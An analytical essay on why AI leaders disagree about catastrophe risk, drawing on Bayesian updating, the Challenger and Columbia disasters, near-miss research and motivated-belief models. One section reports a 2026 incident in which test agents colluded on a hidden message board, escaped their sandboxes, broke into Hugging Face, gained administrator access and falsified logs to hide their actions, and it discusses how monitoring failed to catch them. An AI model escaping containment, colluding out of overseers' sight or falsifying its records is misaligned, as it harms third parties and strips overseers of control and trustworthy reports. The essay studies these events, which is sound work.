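More tests may not correct a biased leader. If the system is dangerous, 40% of its tests still come back clean. Once he leans towards "safe", he also misreads a third of the other 60% as clean, so he reads 60% of all results as clean and his confidence tends to grow. He has about a 26% chance of ending up almost certain that the dangerous system is safe, however many tests he sees. An unbiased leader would almost certainly learn the truth with enough tests. When tests are right 60% of the time, a biased leader can stay wrong permanently if he misreads more than one in six of the results that contradict his view. When tests are right 75% of the time, he can stay wrong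 permanently if he misreads more than one in three. The same bias may also make a leader whose first result is an alarm certain of a danger that doesn't exist.

### When opposite conclusions are reasonable

It can be reasonable to rate a study more highly because it agrees with you. Suppose a student is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Suppose also that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are right only half the time. By Bayes' rule, she should think a study that agrees with her is 62% likely to be sound, but one that disagrees only 26% likely. Perfect reasoning could therefore produce the first finding from 1979, but not the second, at least in this example. The two studies have likelihood ratios of 7/3 and 3/7, which cancel out, so she should still be 90% sure after reading both.

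Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that unbiased people could produce the second finding as well. Their explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, whose meaning depends on a question that the evidence does not answer. Two people who answer that question differently can move in opposite directions, like the polling experts described earlier. For two groups to move apart, however, the people who already hold the higher estimate must also tend to find the new evidence alarming. This is likely if their answers to the question helped form their original opinions. In *Apparent Bias* (2019), they note that many experiments, though not all, have found polarization. A theory based on ambiguity can explain both results, since clear evidence should not drive groups apart.

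Suppose two AI developers both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Both read the same report of an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) that broke its limits before its developer stopped it. The first thinks companies miss most such cases, so one known case suggests many unknown ones. The second thinks companies catch most of them, so the report shows safeguards working. Suppose the first gives such a report a 40% chance of appearing if the danger is real and 20% if it is not. The second gives it 20% if the danger is real and 40% if it is not, because he expects real danger to produce reports of agents that escaped, not ones that were stopped.

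| Developer's view of such cases | Prior | Likelihood ratio | After one report | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies mostly miss them | 10% | 2 | 18% | 31% |
| Companies mostly catch them | 10% | 1/2 | 5% | 2.7% |

After the first report, one developer is worried and the other is calm. The second report makes the worried one more worried and the calm one calmer. To someone who met them only after the first report, this would look just like the students' polarization, although neither developer has made a mistake. (The last column treats the reports as independent evidence. If both came from the same company's monitoring, the second would add less.) If the developers differed only in their priors, the gap between them could still widen in percentage points, but both would move in the same direction.

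The developers disagree about a fact that a search of old records could help settle. If the search showed that companies had missed nine cases for every one they caught, the second developer should accept the first's likelihood ratio and also move to 18%. A biased reader might instead look for faults in the search.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion differs from the report in the example because OpenAI did not stop the agents in time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in isolated environments, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that were meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and looked for help with their tasks on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they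 broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following days they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test would be scored so they could cheat. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked on falsifying records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI quotes one agent that declined to take part and called the activity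 "clearly unethical".

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Both developers in the worked example could find support in this incident. Agents left their first message for each other on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed this kind of activity later that month. But the alert that led the company to uncover the attack came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, researchers later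 found another message board, with about 18,000 messages, that OpenAI's agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki.

On the other hand, OpenAI had not turned on its usual monitoring for these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. But OpenAI reached these conclusions afterwards, and its investigation used hindsight to improve how well its monitors spot this behaviour, so the monitors may look more effective than they would have been in July. One famous failure also doesn't show how often monitoring catches escapes, because an escape that a company stops at once is much less likely to make the news.

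### What the readings disagree about

LeCun, whom Forlini (2026) interviewed for Fortune in October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, gives the most dismissive reading. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September, gives one of the gloomiest. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told the BBC laboratory staff were frightened. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (NPR, 2026) quotes posts in which he discussed the intrusion.

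| Speaker | The intrusion itself | The future | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A pivotal event | "Catastrophic damage" is possible if capabilities grow without guardrails | TimesLIVE |
| OpenAI | A "warning shot" that better safeguards would have caught | Safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities, which may mean slowing down | OpenAI |
| Coxon | A warning shot that makes agreements to slow down more viable | "A strong chance" of human extinction soon unless development slows | NPR; The News International |
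| LeCun | Agents doing as asked in "leaky" sandboxes | Such incidents are "totally preventable" | Forlini |

One disagreement is about what happened. LeCun says the agents did "exactly what they’ve been asked to do", whereas OpenAI says they acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. LeCun's version resembles some early accounts. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Reports published in August make it hard to maintain that the agents acted innocently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope", then carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

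LeCun may have meant, more loosely, that agents told to pass a test tried everything that might help. If so, he and OpenAI mostly disagree about whether to call this obedience. Even so, many of the agents already had the answers they needed. They attacked Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring would also check how they got those answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

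LeCun's criticism of the sandboxes as "horribly designed" is better supported, though somewhat too harsh. OpenAI says it had tested them and that the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. But it also admits that it left important safeguards off, and that the incident "should never have occurred". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. So LeCun and OpenAI broadly agree that better precautions would have prevented this intrusion.

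They disagree about what that means for stronger systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the incident was "clear evidence" that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach similar capabilities soon. LeCun expects gradual progress, not the sudden arrival of an AI that could dominate humanity. In October, the Korean news site iNews24 reported him saying in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft (Park, 2026). If progress is gradual, engineers will have time to learn from each failure. If capabilities jump, or if agents learn to hide from monitors, the same failure is much more worrying.

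The July logs can't settle the disagreement over catastrophe risk. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how well the incidents support the stronger claim that increasingly capable systems may become difficult to control. The incidents are good evidence that present agents will sometimes go well beyond their task and work together to do it, but weaker evidence about whether much stronger agents would do the same against well-prepared defenders. Comparing the hack with incidents six months earlier, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that it "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents got, not estimating the probability of catastrophe, so someone could accept her judgement and still think the remaining distance very hard to cover.

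LeCun seems to think that sandboxes this bad would have failed whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe, which gives a likelihood ratio of about one. Amodei's ratio is presumably above one. In the worked example, the same report reassured one developer and alarmed the other, but nobody in the table is quoted as saying that the intrusion reassured them. TimesLIVE quotes no comment on the intrusion from Zuckerberg or Huang. Their September remarks are about who should respond to the risk, so they provide hardly any evidence of how either man interpreted the reports.

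Some readers may still be biased. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and a reader who shares that suspicion can discount a report without finding anything wrong in it. In this case, though, OpenAI itself published many of the most embarrassing details. A worried reader might make the opposite mistake and overlook the missing safeguards. To detect such a bias, one would have to show similar people the same investigation with the opposite result, as the 1979 experimenters did.

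### Whether anyone changed an estimate

None of Amodei, Altman, LeCun, Zuckerberg and Huang has published both an estimate of catastrophe risk from before the intrusion and a revised estimate that cites it. In September 2026, NDTV still gave Amodei's range as 10% to 25%. Altman called the risk "very low" in July and later would not accept that anyone could estimate it.

Other people say their views changed but don't give figures. In September, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and added that he wasn't sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Nine people told The Irish Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the intrusion to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was advancing too rapidly (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). By November,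 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, according to Axios reporting summarised in Parekh's *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026). These accounts all describe growing concern, but worried employees have more reason to talk to reporters, and by November employees had also seen newer models.

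OpenAI also changed its conduct, pausing some of its training and keeping its largest planned training run on hold for a time, at what it called significant cost. These pauses are stronger evidence of concern than a statement, although the company was partly responding to the capabilities of its next model, Astra.

A leader can take new evidence into account and still give the same figure. If Amodei had held 25% in June and given the intrusion a likelihood ratio of 2, he should have moved to 40%. But his 25% may already have allowed for incidents like this one. He might, for example, have thought such an intrusion 90% likely by the summer of 2026 if the danger was real and 75% likely if it was not. The ratio would be only 1.2, and his estimate would rise to about 29%, a change too small to show up in the round numbers leaders use.

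## Lowering the estimate because nothing has gone wrong

Developers have far more experience of nothing going wrong than of incidents like the July intrusion. They have released increasingly capable models for years, and none has caused a civilisation-scale disaster. A leader can reasonably lower his estimate of the risk somewhat on that evidence, but how far depends on how firmly he held the estimate and whether the models released so far could have caused such a disaster at all. Doctors and rocket engineers have faced the same problem for longer, and some of them lowered their estimates too far.

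### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*. The limit is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

so any higher probability would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations without complications. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above 1%. But a rate of 0.5% would produce the same record more than a fifth of the time.

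For AI catastrophe, the rule offers little reassurance. Three years without one put the upper limit at about one catastrophe a year, and lowering the limit to 5% a year would take 60 years without one. Counting conversations instead of years makes the limit look much smaller, but this is mostly misleading. After a million harmless conversations, the limit is three disasters per million, which is still 30 disasters a day for a service handling ten million conversations a day.

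An upper limit is also not an estimate. To get an estimate, a developer has to combine the clean record with a prior, and two people who start from the same figure can end up far apart. Suppose two developers both expect a hazard of 5% a year, but one holds this view firmly and the other loosely. A gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, can represent both views. It has a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and its average is *a*/*b*. After *t* years without a catastrophe, the average becomes

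*a*/(*b* + *t*).

A prior with shape *a* and rate *b* is like having already seen *a* catastrophes in *b* years. The firm developer's prior has a shape of 1 and a rate of 20, as if he had seen one catastrophe in 20 years. The other developer's prior has a shape of 0.1 and a rate of 2, as if he had seen a tenth of a catastrophe in two years.

| Years without a catastrophe | Firm view | Loose view |
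|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The loose developer's estimate falls to 2% after three quiet years, and the firm developer's after thirty. The loose developer starts out thinking it 56% likely that the hazard is below 0.1% a year. His average is 5% only because he also allows for some very high hazards, which a few quiet years make implausible. Both developers reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they started with different priors. A survey that collected a single number from each would have missed this difference, because both would have answered 5%.

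Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in a medical example. A drug that radiologists had long used caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new drug had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new drug's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. But someone who starts with a loosely held estimate of 0.15%, based on the old drug, should lower it to 0.022%.

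The developer who lowers their estimate faster when nothing goes wrong would also raise it more after an accident. If an accident of the kind both developers were counting happened in the fourth year, and people survived to record it, the firm estimate would rise to 8.3% and the loose one to 18%.

Using the upper limit out of caution can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The rule of three gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.023%. At that maximum, the chance that she had the rare disorder would be 1.8%. Winkler and his co-authors' best estimate of the false-alarm rate was lower, which raised the chance to 5.3%. Similarly, a laboratory whose monitor has never raised a false alarm would take its first alarm too lightly if it assumed the highest false-alarm rate consistent with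 that record.

### Danger that has not begun

These calculations assume that the hazard was there all along. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, there is no danger until the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold. If real AI works like this and no model has yet passed the threshold, three quiet years were certain, however large the danger above it. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and a leader who started with an estimate of 25% should not change it.

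A leader will usually be unsure whether the threshold is behind him. Suppose he thinks the danger is 25% likely to be real. If it is real, he thinks it equally likely that it began three years ago, at 20% a year, or that it has not begun. Three quiet years then had a 76% chance of happening if the danger is real, and his estimate falls to 20%. But if the danger is real, he should now think it 66% likely that it still lies ahead. So the quiet years are better evidence that the danger has not started than that there is none. (Nobody can ever look back on a record that includes human extinction. Whether this weakens the evidence further is disputed.)

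A clean record should reassure a developer more if they expect the next model to be similar to the last. A developer who expects steady progress can count every uneventful release as evidence that the next one will be safe, but one who expects a sudden jump can't use earlier releases as evidence about the models that come after it.

### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings failed to seal it. The shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C), although engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised the night before against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

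Before the Challenger accident, people at NASA held very different views of the shuttle's risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers estimated it at 1 in 300.

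The shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a loss, were too few to show which estimate was right. That record had a 79% chance of happening if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance of being right after those flights. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, which was a thousand times more probable under the engineers' estimate.

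A safety officer had compiled a longer record, counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that with special care NASA might do slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". AI leaders similarly disagree about whether the record of earlier technologies is a good guide to superintelligence.

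Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several of the 24 flights. On one flight, the erosion was a third of what would make a ring fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

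Sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken rules. After working through NASA's archived records, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004). When engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, they first treated it as a possible danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. After the next safe return, that decision became a precedent for flying with similar damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier ones caused no disaster.

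Together, the warnings did not alarm the people who received them. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that damage on one flight was often followed by flights with little or none, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage seemed to have causes that were unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked like a normal part of how the shuttle worked. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also discouraged a long investigation. By the time a risk assessment reached the top review, it had shrunk from a day of argument to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data.

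Feynman compared relying on earlier safe flights to playing Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison, because people sincerely believed, from the engineering analysis and the safe returns, that it was safe to fly. Managers and engineers had accepted the O-ring risk together, and some of those engineers later opposed the final launch. They could have agreed that the risk was acceptable while disagreeing about its size, so Vaughan's account does not contradict Feynman's figures. But it suggests a different remedy. A company whose managers overrule its engineers could become safer by giving the engineers more say, but if a run of safe outcomes has reassured the engineers too, the company needs someone who did not experience that run to assess the risk.

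### Near misses and rare events

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. In their experiments, people who saw a near miss as a success went on to make riskier decisions.

The mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real danger causes a disaster in 5% of years and a near miss in another 30%. If there is no danger, 10% of years still have something that looks like a near miss. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then sees a near miss, should raise that estimate to 25%. If he records the year only as "no disaster", he lowers it to 9.5% instead.

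People do not always make this mistake. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They found that some types of near miss can make people complacent, while others can prompt them to act. Presumably people are more likely to act if they can see how close they came to disaster.

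People can misjudge rare events even when they read the evidence correctly. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the outcomes and probabilities, while the other half clicked a button as often as they liked to see sample outcomes from each gamble. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

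The students who learned from experience drew a median of only 15 samples per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. This can happen without any psychological bias, because a small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Likewise, if an event had a 5% chance of happening each year, 86% of three-year records would show no occurrence.

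Hertwig and colleagues suggest this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents read about rare side effects, whereas doctors rarely see one. People who release AI models for a living may differ in much the same way from people who read about catastrophe scenarios. That is an inference, though, and laboratory staff who see unpublished failures have experience that would raise their estimate of the risk.

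### GPT-2 and learning by deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It held back the full version because it feared malicious uses, and released larger versions in stages until November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cited GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated each early model as practice for that moment. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

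Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who was closely involved in planning GPT-2's release, objected to this account. He argued that releasing the model in stages and sharing the lessons at each stage was entirely consistent with OpenAI's current philosophy (Fortune, 2025).

Finding little misuse of GPT-2 doesn't settle their dispute. The model may have been harmless, the staged release may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. Whether the caution was excessive depends on what OpenAI knew in February 2019, not on what had happened by November.

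OpenAI calls its present approach iterative deployment. The company argues that if AI improves gradually, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It has some evidence that this works. After giving outside developers access to its language models for two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that real use had exposed limitations in its tests. If it had not released the models, it would presumably have kept preparing for the wrong problems.

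The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, rejects this as an answer to the risk of extinction. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to prevent that. It also objects to the implication that meaningful evidence about alignment comes only from companies deploying their systems.

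I think MIRI's objection holds for a failure that nobody survives, and OpenAI's argument holds for most others. A developer can learn from deployment about failures that are visible, recoverable and likely to take a similar form in the next model. How much those lessons help with superintelligence depends on whether its failures will resemble earlier ones, which a record of successful corrections can't establish in advance.

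Some of OpenAI's precautions have loosened since 2019. The company held GPT-2 back for nine months but opened the far more capable ChatGPT to the public on its first day. Its 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax safeguards in response to a rival's release. These changes resemble normalization of deviance, but they have other possible explanations. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model such as GPT-2. The framework clause allows changes because of competitors' releases, rather than because nothing has gone wrong. Establishing normalization would require records like those Vaughan used, showing that staff noticed a warning sign, accepted it, and then cited the uneventful release as a reason to accept the next one. No such records are public for any AI laboratory.

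### Whether the incidents of 2026 reversed the drift

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes staff's early use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not captured, and the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI says doing better on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

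This is good evidence that deployment can teach developers about real failures. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But if a developer takes an uneventful deployment as evidence that the model is safe, and one where something goes wrong as evidence that deployment works, it can never learn that the policy is mistaken. It would be fairer to test whether the fixes still work on the next, more capable model.

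NASA's engineers also thought they were pausing, fixing the problem and resuming when they dealt with the O-rings. Unlike them, OpenAI can read its models' actions in detail, while the engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a flight. It can also repeat a failure in a test without risking a crew. But Feynman warned that a danger that has not yet led to catastrophe may do so next time unless somebody understands it completely. His warning still applies, because nobody claims to understand frontier models that well.

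The intrusion into Hugging Face exposed a gap in the case for gradual deployment. The agents broke out during testing, so a gradual public release would not have prevented it. If models can be dangerous during testing, developers have to take precautions before they have any deployment to learn from.

OpenAI's training pauses later in the summer went further than the fixes in its July post, and suggest that the incidents at least interrupted the drift. It is unclear whether the change will last. After Challenger, NASA reviewed its known hazards, brought astronauts into launch decisions and promised always to treat the shuttle as experimental. But its new safety office never got the direct authority that the commission had recommended, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. NASA lost other improvements over the years, partly, in Vaughan's account,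 because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress.

In 2003, 17 years after the Challenger disaster, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing. Foam may have come loose on every previous mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), and the shuttles had kept returning safely. AI developers will likewise face the harder test after a year or two without a serious incident, when a safety team asks for a delay and the recent record makes it seem unnecessary.

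## Beliefs shaped by commercial stakes

A leader whose company will profit from its next release has a reason to find it reassuring that the last one passed without incident. People can sincerely come to believe something because believing it makes them richer or calmer. Economists call this a motivated belief. They developed their models of it with factory workers, investors and banks in mind, so applying them to AI leaders is an inference.

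### The price of a comforting belief

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market think tank, workers in the model take dangerous jobs for the higher wages, then persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, so they don't buy safety equipment.

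The workers weigh the comfort of believing their job is safe against the money they lose by acting on that belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the belief spares a worker dread he would pay $1,000 a year to avoid. It also stops him from buying equipment that costs $900 a year and would prevent injuries costing him an average of $1,500 a year. The mistake costs him $600 a year, which is less than the comfort is worth to him, so he keeps the belief. If the equipment prevented injuries costing $2,500, the mistake would cost him $1,600, and he would be better off accepting that the job is dangerous. Workers don't need to do this calculation consciously, since the model implies only that people deny dangers more readily when denial costs them less.

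*Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding that workers in more dangerous industries do think their jobs are riskier. But they could still all underestimate the danger by half. Likewise, an AI leader with a commercial stake might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% when someone with the same evidence and nothing to gain would put it at 20%.

### How denial spreads

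In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when some people's denial of a danger makes others more likely to deny it too. In his model, everyone in a group sees the same good or bad news about a joint project, and each person either accepts it or puts it out of mind. People care about what will happen and about how pleasant or frightening it is to anticipate.

This example applies this to ten laboratories, using invented numbers. Building a new technology costs each laboratory 0.5. Each laboratory that builds it adds 1 to everyone's future if the technology is safe and subtracts 1 if it is dangerous. At first there is an 80% chance that it is safe, but then news arrives that it is dangerous. A leader who denies the news goes on building. Each leader values looking forward to a future 12% as much as living through it.

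| The other nine | Future if he faces the news | Future he expects if he denies it | Comfort of denial | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop | 0 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Deny the news and build | −9 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A leader who denies the danger loses 1.5 whether or not the others build, 0.5 from building and 1 from his own laboratory's share of the damage. If the others have stopped, the truth is not very frightening, and the comfort of denying it isn't worth that loss. If the others are building, the truth is much worse, and denial is worth it. He knows that people who deny bad news remember good news either way, so he then falls back on the original 80% and expects 6 rather than 10. Both rows are stable, so the ten laboratories could all face the danger and lose nothing, or all deny it and lose 10.5 each.

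Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Denial is contagious when other people's denial makes the situation worse, and it limits itself when their optimism helps, as it might in a sports team. Contagious denial differs from an informational cascade because everyone has seen the same news and no one learns anything from anyone else.

People lose less by denying a danger when their own choices have less effect on the outcome. If there were a hundred laboratories, each responsible for a hundredth of the outcome and facing a tenth of the earlier building cost, a leader would lose only 0.15 by denying the danger. He would then deny it even if everyone else acknowledged it.

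A leader who thinks a rival will build superintelligence anyway is in much the same position as the leader in the bottom row. He can do little to prevent the danger he expects, so he has more to gain from not believing in it. He may also have decided that stopping alone is pointless and that he will build superintelligence whether or not he believes it is dangerous. A false sense of safety would then comfort him without changing that decision.

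This reasoning has limits, because a leader's estimate also affects how much he spends on safety, and a mistaken one can do harm even if he would have built anyway. And the head of the leading laboratory can't easily claim that his choices hardly matter, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leading firm can reduce the danger by stopping.

Commercial stakes may also bias beliefs other than the risk estimate. A leader who accepts a 25% chance of catastrophe might still find it convenient to believe that a rival would build the system anyway, since this lets him keep building with a clear conscience. His risk estimate would show no sign of this bias, so a survey of such estimates wouldn't reveal it.

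Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures that involve a new and complex technology, a large likely profit and a small chance of disaster, and that participants can't easily leave. Frontier laboratories fit most of this description. Their researchers can usually find other jobs, but changing jobs wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that affects everyone. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of a problem with no exit.

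In the ten-laboratory example, either everyone acknowledges the danger or everyone denies it, whereas real AI leaders are split. Bénabou's fuller model allows people to differ in how much they value hope and how much others' decisions affect them. Beliefs then tend to spread from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's delusion, while a worker's delusion does the manager little harm. The model may therefore explain agreement within a company better than disagreement between companies.

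It also gives companies a reason to protect dissenters before there is any bad news, because afterward everyone may prefer not to listen. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could help, as long as the companies can't shut them out after a bad result.

### Negotiators with the same case file

Experiments show that a personal stake can bias people's predictions even when they gain by being accurate. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other to be the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages about the case. They didn't know that a real judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560.

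Each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for coming close. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award applied. The results counted towards their course grades.

On average, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants. Nine of the 26 pairs who negotiated in this way never reached a deal, although both sides lost money by holding out. Roles were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar priors, and they had read the same evidence. The difference must have come mainly from their roles. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of this research by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the information. It also reports signs of the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in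 Pennsylvania.

Another 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their guesses was only $4,676, and all but one of the pairs settled. The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, but that did not help. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

An AI leader who admits that money biases other executives' judgement may therefore still not have corrected his own. Before each release, a laboratory could instead ask its leaders to write down the best evidence that their own system is dangerous. It is unknown whether this would work for someone with a fortune at stake and years invested in the company, because the students had held their roles only briefly and had little at stake beyond a grade.

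AI leaders also chose their companies, so the experiment does not show how much of their disagreement comes from their commercial stakes. People who think AI is safe are presumably more willing to make a career of building it. If those with the most to gain gave the lowest estimates of catastrophe risk, they may have held those opinions before they had a stake.

### Bankers who bought houses

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people suspected Wall Street of knowingly selling bad mortgage investments. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at bankers' own homes. They compared 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of turning mortgages into tradable investments, with 400 financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. Public records showed when each person had bought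 and sold homes.

A manager who expected a crash should have sold their home before 2007, or at least avoided buying more property. But in 2005, near the top of the boom, the securitization managers bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 times for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts remained clear after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for owning several homes, but the difference from the lawyers could have been chance. The managers were no more likely than either group to sell their homes before the crash.

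Over the decade, the managers' trades left them 3.8 percentage points worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with. Each of the other groups ended up about 2 points worse off by the same measure. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities, who might have been expected to know the most, did worse than managers at firms that bought them.

These managers probably didn't secretly fear a housing crash. Their pay had risen faster than the analysts', which could explain some of the purchases, but Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers were more cautious relative to their incomes. So people can depend on a boom for their jobs, and see it up close, without recognizing the danger.

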